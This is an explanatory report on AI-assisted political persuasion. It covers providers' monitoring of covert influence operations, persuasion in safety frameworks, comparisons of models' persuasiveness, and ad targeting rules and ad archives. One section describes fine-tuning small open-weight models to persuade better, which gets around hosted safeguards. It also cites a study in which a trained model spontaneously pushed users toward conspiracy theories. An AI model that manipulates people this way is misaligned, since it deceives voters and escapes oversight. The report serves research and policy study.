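Since October 2026, OpenAI's product has made a cartoon instead of a photorealistic image when a user asks for a picture that depicts election interference or might discourage voting. This still allows satire but makes the picture harder to pass off as evidence. It depends on recognizing what the image shows, which is easier than recognizing the user's intent. Written arguments have no equivalent safeguard, because true and false statements can look equally realistic.

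### What providers can see

An AI provider can monitor use at the account level and review many requests over time. It has to recognize signs of coordination or deception, and it has evidence that an ad platform lacks, such as drafts, instructions and sometimes the operators' own paperwork.

In June 2026, OpenAI described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that it had banned for covertly trying to influence American debates about AI (OpenAI, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026). The operators used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas. They also asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which revealed how they tried to keep the operation secret (OpenAI, *June 2026 Threat Report*, 2026). A social media company would have seen the finished posts but not these reports.

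An earlier case shows refusal and monitoring working together. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The refusal blocked only that request, but the same person also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about a wider set of covert operations, and OpenAI used this material to describe a sustained effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026).

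OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) gave the clearest account of an operation's reach. OpenAI had banned a group of accounts that very likely came from Russia. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts and comments for Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. They were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel, whose website ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favored Russia.

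Typical posts received few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. The operation's Telegram channels had more, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far an influence operation spreads. Category Three means activity on several platforms with some signs of reaching real audiences.

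Much of the operation did not depend on OpenAI's models. The country reports came from elsewhere, and OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that the operators had copied 34 of them from other websites. Closing the ChatGPT accounts removed one source of posts but did not delete the website or the Telegram channels. However, OpenAI also published the institute's name, which gave platforms and journalists something to look for.

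Operators often use several AI models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, so each provider may see only part of an operation. Some also come back after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a returning operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for video models, apparently from other companies.

These reports are useful as case studies, but they cannot show how much monitoring reduces persuasion, because they cover only the operations that OpenAI caught. The low reach of those operations might mean that covert operations usually fail, that OpenAI stopped these ones early, or that more successful ones escaped notice. The reports also concern people who hid their identity, so they would not include an American campaign that used AI openly, even if it persuaded more voters than the fake institute did.

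### Persuasion in safety frameworks

AI developers also publish frameworks for deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI graded four risks from low to critical: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories tracked in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now covers three other categories. It said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, along with restrictions on campaigning and investigations of misuse.

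Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory matter, or as one for its usage rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objected more strongly. He had considered persuasion one of the best things to include in the framework's first version, and noted that similar frameworks at other companies left it out.

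OpenAI put persuasion back on its official list of risks in May 2026, under the name "harmful manipulation". OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The framework defines harmful manipulation to include influence operations and election interference. It sets out levels of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring models after release may suit this risk better than testing them beforehand.

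The harm from a persuasive model depends on who uses it and how many people they reach, and a laboratory test cannot measure either. But monitoring works only where the provider can see how the model is used, and it starts only after release. A test before release could at least reveal a sudden jump in persuasiveness.

Other developers have gone further in some respects. Before launching Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Anthropic tested how well the models could run influence operations, though the tests measured completed tasks rather than changed opinions. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, one of twelve policies that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares.

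### Differences between frontier models

If some models persuade much better than others, it matters which ones have strong safeguards. In November 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le ran a second experiment in which four models argued against the existing views of people in a sample of 6,157. The models were told either simply to persuade or to rely on information. The table shows the share of people, in percentage points, each model moved to the position it argued for.

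| Model | Overall | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The overall figures are uncertain, with standard errors of 3 to 5 points, because the effects varied a lot between issues and sides. The gap between the top and bottom models is clearer on the minimum wage alone, where Claude moved 16.7% of people and Grok 10.7%, each with a standard error of 1.4 points. Claude also came first and Grok last on immigration. An earlier Claude model led the first experiment, in August 2025.

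Anthropic had the most persuasive model in the comparison, even though it trains its models for balance and restricts deceptive campaigning. Those safeguards are not designed to make the model argue badly when a user asks for an argument.

The instruction mattered as much as the choice of model. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with the plain instruction and the least persuasive with the information instruction, so a developer that tested only one instruction could badly misjudge how persuasive its model is.

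The differences between models also limit what one company can achieve alone. If a campaign lost access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and switched to Grok 4, its cost per persuaded voter would rise by about 58% on the overall figures, assuming the cost of recruiting people stayed the same. That would be a real obstacle, but a smaller one than doubling the price of an audience.

### Small models without a provider

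Monitoring and account closures do not work on an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer. The published model does include trained refusals and even-handedness, but further training can change them.

Such training can also make a small model more persuasive. In the large British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took a version of Llama with eight billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, and optimized it for persuasion. Its average effect rose from about 6 to 9 points on the 100-point scale, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. The researchers concluded that people with limited computing power could get around the safeguards on the largest commercial models.

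Part of the method weakens that conclusion a little. It relied on a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's own service, so OpenAI could in principle have noticed that step. A group that used only open-weight models would avoid this, but the experiment did not test how well such a group would do.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence in the same direction. In the study, 835 Americans read texts on ten political and social issues. Persuasion training made a Llama model of the same size 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than an earlier version of it. A further stage of training brought no detectable gain.

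They did not preregister their analysis, and their finding that GPT-4 persuaded no better than a neutral text does not fit most other research. They also disagree with Hackenburg and colleagues about which kind of training helps. The two studies support the claim that small models can learn to persuade better, but not a precise estimate of how much.

Training a model to persuade on harmless topics can also lead it to attempt persuasion on harmful ones. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained a small open-weight model on truthful arguments about harmless topics. They then had it talk to simulated users about other claims, without asking it to persuade anyone. The share of replies in which the model tried to persuade the user of a conspiracy theory rose from 23% to 59%. The study did not measure whether these attempts succeeded. A company that trains a model to sell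 products could unintentionally make it more likely to attempt persuasion on other subjects.

If safeguards on hosted services worked perfectly, a campaign forced to switch from GPT-4o to the small Llama would lose roughly a quarter of its effect per conversation. A later version of GPT-4o, the strongest commercial model that Hackenburg and colleagues tested without extra training, had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with about 9 for the small Llama. These figures come from separate experiments with models that are now old, so today's gap may be wider or narrower.

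## Limits on targeting

No provider monitors a small model running on a laptop, but a campaign that puts the model's messages into paid ads still has to choose an audience with a platform's tools. Rules on those tools apply no matter which model wrote the ad. How much these rules limit AI persuasion depends on how much a campaign gains from choosing its readers and writing to them individually.

### How an advertiser builds an audience

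The Ohio committee defines its audience, people aged 45 to 64 around Youngstown, by age and location alone. It could narrow that audience with interest categories, which the platform assigns to users based on their activity on the service, such as the pages they follow. It could also upload a contact list, such as past donors' email addresses. The platform would match the addresses to accounts, and the committee could then show its ad to those people or exclude them.

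A committee can target a lookalike audience without knowing which characteristics its members share with the people on the committee's list. Dobber and colleagues reported in 2019 that almost all Dutch parties used this tool on Facebook.

The preamble to the European Union's TTPA distinguishes targeting from ad delivery, which is the platform's own choice of who sees the ad. Targeting uses personal data to address an ad to certain people or to exclude them. Ad delivery is the automated use of personal data to increase an ad's circulation, reach or visibility. The preamble notes that delivery algorithms can have effects the sponsor did not intend.

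### The limits since 2019

In November 2019, Google announced in *An update on our political ads policy* that election advertisers could choose audiences only by age, gender and location, down to the postal code. Until then, verified advertisers in the United States could also use public voter records and broad political affiliation. NDTV reported that they could also use data from people's behaviour, such as their searches. Google kept contextual targeting, which places an ad next to content on a subject, such as a story about the economy.

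Google began enforcing the limits in the United Kingdom within a week, ahead of a general election, and in most of the world on January 6, 2020. It argued that election ads would work more like those on television and in print, so more people would see the same ads and could discuss them. That day, it also banned the use of political affiliation in personalized ads worldwide (Google, 2019).

Meta took a narrower step in January 2022. For all ads, it removed interest categories that people might consider sensitive, including those related to health, race, religion, sexual orientation and political beliefs. Advertisers could still use contact lists, lookalike audiences and location targeting, so a campaign could reach its supporters and people who resembled them.

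Besides requiring consent, the TTPA imposes a blanket ban on profiling with special categories of data, such as data revealing ethnic origin, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. This is stricter than the EU's general privacy law, under which explicit consent can make the use of sensitive data lawful, as Dobber and colleagues explain. The TTPA also bars the use of data about people the company knows are at least a year below voting age, which protects those under 17 where people vote at 18.

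| Tool | Google's limits (2019) | Meta's limits (2022) | TTPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and location | Kept, down to postal code | Kept | Consent |
| Interest categories | Removed | Sensitive ones removed | Consent; no profiling with sensitive data |
| Contact lists | Removed | Kept | Consent |
| Lookalike audiences | Removed | Kept | Consent; no profiling with sensitive data |
| The platform's own delivery | Not covered | Not covered | Consent; no profiling with sensitive data |

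The last row shows the largest difference, because Google and Meta restricted only the advertiser's choices. It is less clear how the European rules work in practice. The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2026), which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, was still preparing guidelines in March 2026, more than five months after the law began to apply in full. It asked companies how they obtain consent, what they offer to people who refuse, and how they distinguish permitted personalization from banned profiling.

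### Experiments on tailored messages

A targeting limit can stop a campaign from tailoring its message to the reader, or from spending its money only on the people it most wants to reach. Researchers have mostly measured the first effect.

In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues published the most favourable result for targeting, in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. MIT News describes the study's two phases in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. In the first, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video ads or read basic information about a policy. The policies were universal basic income and an immigration bill, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person.

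In the second phase, more than 5,000 new participants saw the ad that had done best overall, an ad picked at random, or the ad that the model picked for them. A control group saw no ad. The model's choice was up to 70% more effective than the best single ad. Targeting by one characteristic, such as party affiliation, worked as well as combining up to four.

The advantage of targeting also depended on the issue. Velez and colleagues report that both random and optimized ads shifted opinion on basic income, but only targeted ads clearly shifted opinion on the immigration policy. The model chose from a stock of finished videos and did not write messages for individuals.

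Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested messages that an AI wrote for each reader. They asked 8,587 Americans about ten traits, including age, education, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. For some readers it used between one and nine of their real traits, and for others it used false ones. For a third group it had no personal information and wrote the most persuasive message it could.

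The generic message moved opinions by 6.20 percentage points, the correctly tailored one by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.12. The difference between the generic and correctly tailored messages was not statistically significant overall, but on sanctions against China the tailored message did clearly worse, moving opinions by 7.29 points compared with 11.94 for the generic one. Giving GPT-4 more of the reader's traits made no detectable difference, and readers were slightly more likely to identify a tailored message as AI-written.

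In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) tested whether British participants found ads more persuasive when the ads suited their openness to experience, a personality trait that is roughly an appetite for new things. Two of the four studies, with 440 and 804 people, used real political ads from Facebook. The other two, with about 800 people each, used ads that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten to appeal to people with high or low openness.

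People rated an ad as less persuasive the worse it fitted their personality. The effect was small, and with ChatGPT's ads it was less than half as large as with the real ones. With GPT-3 it narrowly missed statistical significance. Simchon and colleagues estimated that removing the typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 people who saw the ads. But they counted people as persuaded if their rating of the ad passed the midpoint of a five-point scale, and did not measure whether anyone changed their opinion of the policy or party.

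The large British experiments on chatbots give the most precise estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving a model personal information. The simplest put the person's initial opinion, and their written reasons for it, into the model's instructions. The other two used this information and nine facts about the person, such as age and party, to train either the model itself or a second model that chose between its possible replies.

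Personalization added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method added more than 1 point in any study. Instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. A campaign with little time to improve its chatbot would therefore gain more persuasion by rewriting the prompt than by buying data about voters.

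Smaller studies have mostly had similar results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that AI messages shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear advantage for tailored ones. The LSE Impact Blog (2025) reports a comparable result for very finely targeted messages about climate policy.

Results from 2026 have not changed this much. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that language models outperformed people in appeals for donations across levels of personalization, which suggests that their advantage did not depend on tailoring. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the assistant could draw on weeks of conversation with each user, and participants who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences from their previous assistant. The hidden arguments still had little effect, so knowledge of the user was not enough to make an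 argument persuasive when it was made in passing. The experiment cannot isolate what personalization contributed, because every group had it.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because studies compare tailored messages with different alternatives. In Hackenburg and Margetts, the tailored message was 55% more effective than a wrongly tailored one but 22% less effective than a generic one. Simchon and colleagues compared ads that fitted the reader with ads that did not, a comparison more likely to favour tailoring. The generic comparison is the right one for judging a limit on targeting, because a campaign that lost its targeting data would send everyone its best generic message.

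How messages are matched to people also matters. Tappin's team used the responses of thousands of people to learn which ad worked on whom, while GPT-4 inferred what would work from a list of traits. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that its inferences may have been poor, or that it may have relied on stereotypes that put readers off. They also suggest that the best argument for a policy may be the same for most people.

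If targeting works because campaigns learn from data, AI removes only part of the effort. A model can write a hundred ads in minutes, but the campaign still has to find thousands of people to test them on. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, notes that a company selling products can see who buys them, while a campaign rarely gets reliable information about how people voted.

The null result for GPT-4 is also old and narrow, since it comes from one model in July 2023, prompted in one way. When Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz warned against reading too much into it, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) and wrote that they expected later experiments to find some advantage from targeting. The 0.43-point advantage in the chatbot study fits that expectation, though it is small.

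### Tailoring against reach

Suppose the committee's ad reaches 200,000 people and a generic version changes the minds of 1% of them, or 2,000. In the chatbot experiments, personal data added 0.43 points to an average effect of 9.4, a gain of about 5%. With that gain, a tailored ad would change about 2,090 minds, and a rule that ended tailoring would reduce that number by about 90. With the 70% gain from Tappin's study, the tailored ad would change 3,400 minds, and the rule would reduce that number by 1,400.

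Now suppose that 40% of those people refuse consent, so the platform shows them no political ads. The committee loses 800 of its original 2,000. That is about nine times the loss from ending tailoring if tailoring's gain is 5%, but only a little over half of it if the gain is 70%. Ending tailoring has the same effect as putting 4% of the audience out of reach if the gain is 5%, and 41% if the gain is 70%. The gains in most of the AI experiments are closer to 5%.

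The 800 is an upper limit for a campaign on a tight budget, because it could show its ad to other people instead. It would then lose the ability to choose who sees the ad. Suppose one adult in four around Youngstown is an undecided voter, the committee has a list of them, and nobody else is open to persuasion. Without the list, the committee has to pay for four showings to reach one undecided voter, so its cost per persuaded voter quadruples even though the message is the same.

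No real list is that accurate, so the true increase would be smaller. The experiments above do not measure this increase, because everyone in the treatment groups received messages. It may be the most valuable thing a targeting limit takes away, but it has little to do with AI, since a campaign with a human copywriter would lose just as much.

### Ways around a limit

Removing a targeting option does not produce a balanced audience. In *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) studied more than 110,000 Facebook and Instagram ads run by parties and candidates from 25 EU countries before the 2024 European elections. They focused on the ads that did not target by gender.

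Men accounted for 54.1% of all views. The gap between the male and female shares was 6.2 percentage points larger for populist parties than for other parties, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the ad's content, timing, target ages and country. If the audience for another party's ad is 54% men and 46% women, the audience for a comparable populist ad would be about 57% men and 43% women. Compared with centrist parties, the gap was 7.0 points larger for the far right and 7.4 points smaller for the far left. In Sweden, before any adjustment, men made up 71% of the audience for far-right ads, while women made up 56% of the audience for far-left ads.

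Bär and colleagues think the algorithm probably learned from past behaviour that men respond more to populist ads, but they warn that their data cannot prove this. In particular, they had no information on the interests or locations that advertisers chose. A party that aimed its ads at football fans, for example, would reach a mostly male audience through its own targeting, even without selecting a gender.

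If their explanation is right, delivery algorithms are especially useful to a campaign with a language model. The committee could submit forty versions of its ad to one broad audience and let the platform find out who responds to each. This would come close to microtargeting without the committee specifying any traits to target. The TTPA covers this kind of delivery, but Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU as the law took effect, so researchers cannot compare Meta's delivery of lawful political ads before and after.

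Advertisers can also replace a forbidden category with a proxy. Dobber and colleagues describe how DENK, a Dutch pro-immigrant party, aimed ads at people who used a certain SIM card for cheap calls outside the EU. Most of those users were immigrants, so the party could reach immigrants without using an ethnicity category. Postal codes, which Google still allows, can serve the same purpose. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* mentions a Dutch foundation that combined polls with data such as municipal records to locate parties' supporters. The TTPA's preamble counts inferred information as personal data, which may bring some proxies within the law. A regulator would still have to show that the SIM card was a proxy for ethnic origin.

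A chatbot doesn't need targeting data, because it can ask voters about their concerns. If a voter says that the cost of a policy worries them, the model can address that worry in its next reply, and no rule on ad targeting applies. Personal data may have added so little in the British experiments partly because the model without it could get information about the person during the conversation.

### Whether the European rules went too far

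*How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU* argues against the TTPA's targeting rules. Who Targets Me, a group that monitors political ads, wrote the essay after Meta announced its withdrawal. The essay argues that the EU should have settled for common transparency standards and checks on advertisers, which Meta could broadly accept. Meta could not guarantee that its ad system used no sensitive data, so it could not promise to keep such data out of political ads. The targeting rules also forced platforms to treat political ads differently from all other ads, which requires a clear line between the two that does not exist.

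Who Targets Me still calls Meta "slippery and cowardly" for welcoming regulation and then announcing its withdrawal only 75 days before the rules applied in full. It also considered a large fine very unlikely. The explanation fits Meta better than Google, which had given up targeting by contact lists and interest categories years earlier and left anyway. But Google's remaining options (age, gender and location) can also depend on personal data, in which case the TTPA would require separate consent.

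Baiocco (2021), in *Benefits of "Microtargeting"*, objects to targeting bans in general. He argues that cheap targeting lets ordinary people and grassroots groups find an audience, so a ban favours the wealthy and the status quo. Dobber and colleagues warn that the cost of microtargeting gives large, well-funded parties an advantage. Both could be right, since a small group benefits from being able to buy one small audience, but only a large party can afford the data and staff to target a hundred of them.

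The best arguments for limits hold even if tailored messages are no more persuasive than others. Dobber and colleagues point out that a party can use targeting to ignore groups it considers unimportant, or to discourage its opponents' supporters from voting. If every voter hears about a different issue, the public cannot tell what a candidate cares about most, and the winner's mandate is hard to interpret. Collecting data for targeting also puts people's privacy at risk.

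A milder option would be to tell people when an ad is targeted at them. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings in three studies, and the personality-matched ads kept a persuasive advantage.

A law closer to Google's 2019 policy would be easier for platforms to follow. It would bar campaigns from using contact lists, lookalike audiences and interest categories, which they need to pick out undecided voters, but it would not require a company to account for every piece of data in its delivery algorithm. The drawback is that the algorithm could still choose the audience on its own.

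## Public archives of political ads

If Meta's algorithm delivers the Ohio committee's video mainly to men in Youngstown, a reporter in Columbus is unlikely to come across it but can look it up in an ad archive. The archive does not block the video, so it can limit persuasion only by changing what the buyer, the buyer's opponents or outside investigators do.

A buyer who expects reporters to read an ad may tone it down or not run it. This deterrent should work best on candidates and parties because they have reputations to protect. It does little against a buyer who hides an ad's political purpose, because the ad then stays out of the political archive.

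Opponents can use an archive to find an ad and answer it. In Zaller's terms, an answer could give viewers the context they need to reject the ad. But it has to reach the same people, and there is little time. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) found that half of the political ads on Facebook ran for less than three days. Opponents also have more to read if a campaign uses a language model to write, say, forty versions of an ad.

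Investigators can search an archive for ads that break the law or the platform's rules and press the platform or a regulator to act. Most research on archives concerns this use. The main audits did not measure whether archives deter ad buyers or whether opponents' replies to ads change anyone's mind.

### What an entry contains

*A Cross-Country Analysis of Electoral Advertising on Meta and Google* (Meyer, 2025) examined the two companies' archives during the 2024 European elections. Ten research hubs of the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network that studies disinformation, looked up party ads in fifteen countries. Besides the ads themselves, they found the following information.

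| Detail | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | Name, plus the payer if different | Name only |
| Dates | Start and end | First and last shown |
| Spending | Amount in euros | Amount in euros |
| Audience reached | Accounts, by location, age and gender | Number of showings, as a broad range |
| Targeting | Location, age and gender | Location, age and gender |
| Search | By advertiser, date or keyword | By advertiser or date |
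| Use of AI in targeting or delivery | Not shown | Not shown |

The hubs compared the entries with 19 details that the TTPA would later require. They could not assess three of these, partly because the archives did not link to the original ads. Of the remaining 16, Meta's archive fully provided 9 and Google's 7.

Meta reports spending on each ad only as a range, and the top range has no upper limit. *The Houdini Ads* (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 Hungarian ads. Of these, 21 were in the top range, which starts at one million forints (about €2,600), so the study could give only a minimum total cost of €64,300 for the 47 ads.

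TikTok has banned political ads since 2019, so it has no separate archive for them, only a general library of commercial content. *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a brief by the European civil liberties group Liberties, describes searches of that library in early 2026. The name of Hungary's then ruling party, Fidesz, returned 29 ads, while the names of the prime minister, the main opposition leader and the main opposition party returned none. The search seemed to match only exact phrases, and results sometimes disappeared as the researchers scrolled.

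The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to keep a searchable archive of every ad they show in the EU, political or not, for a year after the ad last runs. Meta extended its ad library to cover all such ads in August 2023. If a platform fails to identify an ad as political, researchers can therefore still find it after it stops running in the EU, but not in the United States.

### Political ads that the archives miss

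An ad enters a political archive when its buyer declares it political or the platform recognizes it as such. In *A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library* (2020), Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy studied the first year of Facebook's American archive, from May 2018 to June 2019. They downloaded about 3.7 million ads and checked whether each named a payer.

In the archive, 54.6% of pages had never named who paid for their ads, and Facebook caught those ads only after people had begun to see them. These undisclosed ads cost at least $37 million, about 6% of all spending in the archive. The study could not count the ads that Facebook missed.

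The archive was also unstable. Facebook restored 46,210 ads after the researchers pointed out that the ads had become inaccessible. The researchers might not have noticed without their own copy.

To count the missed ads, Le Pochat and colleagues needed data from outside the political archive. Every day from July 2020 to February 2021, they collected the active ads of every page known to have run a political ad. They checked each ad again 14 days after it first appeared to see whether Facebook had marked it as political. This gave them 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages.

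Facebook caught 72,678 undeclared ads within those 14 days. Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 300 of those from the United States. They judged 55% to be non-political and 22% political, and could not agree on the rest. Facebook also missed 116,963 ads from pages with a plainly political purpose, such as those of candidates and parties.

Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* estimates that Facebook misjudged 83% of the undeclared ads that either Facebook or the researchers considered political. This figure applies the American rate of false alarms to the whole world and leaves out ads that Facebook stopped before they ran. Facebook said it had rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States before the 2020 election because the advertisers had not completed its authorization process, although some may have been repeat attempts.

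Detection often came too late to protect viewers. The ads that Facebook caught within 14 days had already received more than 2 billion views. It caught about 55,000 ads only after they had finished or had run for more than a week. Adding those ads to the archive helped researchers, but it did little or nothing to reduce exposure.

The share of political ads that Facebook caught undeclared fell from 9.7% in the earlier study to 1.7%, which may mean that more advertisers had learned the rules. But when Facebook paused political ads after the 2020 election, 1,018 American advertisers that had previously run only political ads ran 71,426 undeclared ones. Some advertisers will stop declaring their political ads when doing so would get the ads blocked.

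### The 92% estimate for Europe

Europe's broader archive let researchers search all ads for political ones, including ads from pages that had never declared a political ad. Bouchaud and Liénard (2024) did this for 16 EU countries in *Beyond the Guidelines* and estimated that Meta caught only 7.7% of undeclared political ads.

*No Embargo In Sight* (Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin, 2024), an earlier version of the study, explains the method. The researchers labelled more than 3,000 ads by hand in 14 languages, following Meta's own definition of a political ad, and used them to train a language model to recognize political text. They then ran the model on 30 million ads from January and February 2024. In doubtful cases, they chose the label that favoured Meta's decisions.

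That version estimated that buyers had failed to declare 66% of political ads and that Meta had caught fewer than 5% of those. Together, these figures suggest that about 63% of all political ads ran without a political label. The 92.3% is therefore a measure of Meta's performance on undeclared ads, not the share of all political ads missing from the archive.

The estimate depends on how often the model mistook ordinary ads for political ones. If half of the undeclared ads it flagged were false alarms, and Meta had correctly left all of those alone, then Meta caught about 15% of the undeclared ads that really were political. The exact figure is uncertain, but even with an error that large, Meta would have missed most of them.

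Meta's detection rate also varied by country. In the earlier version, Meta caught 22.8% of undeclared political ads in Ireland but only 3.9% in Hungary. It also missed ads that should have been easy to recognize, catching only 16.3% of the 293 undeclared political ads in France that named President Emmanuel Macron.

The risk of blocking legitimate ads makes Meta's task harder than Bouchaud suggested in CNRS News' *Russian propaganda floods Europe's social networks* (2024), where he said that he had built his detection tool alone in a month and that Meta simply lacked the will to do the same. About 98% of the ads he studied were commercial, so a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of those would have blocked about 294,000 legitimate ads in two months. Such errors are tolerable when a researcher is estimating a total, but not when they remove a shopkeeper's ad. Meta already makes many of these mistakes,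 since about 60% of the undeclared ads it treated as political did not seem to meet its definition.

Studies that use only the political archive miss the ads it leaves out. In *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) analyzed 56,224 ads but warned that their data might omit political ads that nobody had flagged.

### Finding campaigns that hide their connections

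Archives have been more useful for finding related ads. Edelson and colleagues grouped advertisers with similar ads and found 16 clusters whose members were probably posing as unconnected groups. The clusters had spent more than $4 million in total.

Bouchaud and colleagues searched for near-identical texts, translations and rewordings. They traced a pro-Russian campaign whose ads reached 38 million accounts in France and Germany, counting an account once for each ad it received. Meta had acted on fewer than 20% of those ads. The researchers said that Meta's archive made the investigation possible and that X, Snapchat and Bing had not made comparable data available.

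Searching by meaning matters more when campaigns use language models. A model can reword an ad a hundred times, so a search for copied text can miss the new versions, but a search by meaning can still link them because they make the same argument. Searching by meaning would work less well against a campaign that gave each fake group a different argument. If an ad leads to a chatbot, the archive contains the ad but not the conversation.

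### What an entry leaves out

Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues (2026) followed four pages that ran AI-made videos in a single Hungarian constituency to find out how quickly and how well Meta enforced its ban on political ads. *The Enforcement Gap*, written after Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026, lists the information they needed but could not find in Meta's ad library.

The library shows whether an ad is currently classified as political, but not when Meta classified it. The researchers repeatedly found an ad without a political label at one check and with a label at the next, sometimes after the ad had stopped running. Liberties reports that of 456 ads by politicians and groups linked to Fidesz, Meta had classified 31% as political by February 13, 2026, and 71% three days later. Someone who looked only at the later figure could not tell how many people had seen the ads before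 Meta classified them.

It is also often unclear why an ad stopped running. The library gives the dates on which the ad first and last appeared, but doesn't always distinguish an ad that Meta removed from one that reached its planned end. If a buyer runs the same video again the next day, this could be an attempt to get around a removal or a new booking.

The researchers could see that a video was synthetic, but Meta's public ad library does not show whether viewers saw a label disclosing the use of AI. As a result, no one can use the library to measure how well labelling works.

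The researchers also could not establish who ran the four pages. The library lists ads by page, so one operator can appear as several unrelated advertisers, and a new page starts with no visible history. The TTPA requires a political ad's notice to show whether a platform has suspended an earlier version for breaking the law, which would help connect repeated attempts. Neither Meta's nor Google's archive had that information when Meyer's team examined them.

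### How the European archives shrank

When Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU in October 2025, it merged its political archive into its general library. The merged library was harder to use and contained less data, according to Liberties. By August 2025, Meta had already stopped showing which audiences advertisers had chosen, so Meyer's team could not recheck its findings on targeting.

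Meta still gives spending figures for ads that it classifies as political, but under the ban these are mostly ads that it has caught. An ad that Meta's filter misses also avoids this fuller disclosure. Liberties' *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2025) reports that, for some ads Meta removed around the cut-off date, the library kept the spending and audience figures but hid the text or video.

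Google ended its EU political ads report in September 2025. 404 Media's *Google Just Removed Seven Years of Political Advertising History from 27 Countries* (2025) reported that the ads no longer appeared in Google's transparency tool. Yet Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) said that old election ads would stay in its general Ads Transparency Center, subject to its retention policies. That archive has no keyword search, so users must already know the advertiser's name to find any that remain. Telex's *Fidesz sneaks its political ads through Google's filters via Polish company* (2025) also found the archive's entries much less detailed than those in the political ads report.

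Google also moved many older political ads into non-political categories. According to the 2025 Liberties brief, the Budapest research institute Political Capital found that this happened to 60–70% of the previously labelled political ads that major Hungarian parties had run on Google in the past year. Some ended up under "Home & Garden". The 2026 brief gives the same figure but sounds as if it covers the whole EU. Anyone who added up only the ads still labelled as political would underestimate what the Hungarian parties had spent. Hunyadi and colleagues could not determine why Google had made the changes.

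Some dates also changed. Telex's *Google didn't anticipate Fidesz not declaring their ads as political* (2025) shows two pictures of the same archive entry. On September 28, the entry listed the ad as still running after Google's ban. By October 9, it listed the ad's last date as September 22, the day the ban began. The change might have corrected a technical error, but a Political Capital analyst had seen another Fidesz ad on September 23 that the archive also listed as ending on September 22.

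When Google stops an ad for breaking its rules, it removes the ad from the public archive. Meta keeps such ads in its library, where users can click through to see them. Political Capital used Meta's library to find 162 ads that Fidesz candidates had run in January 2026, according to Lakmusz's *Despite Meta’s ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026). To study the ads Google removes, investigators have to know whom to watch and save the ads while they are running.

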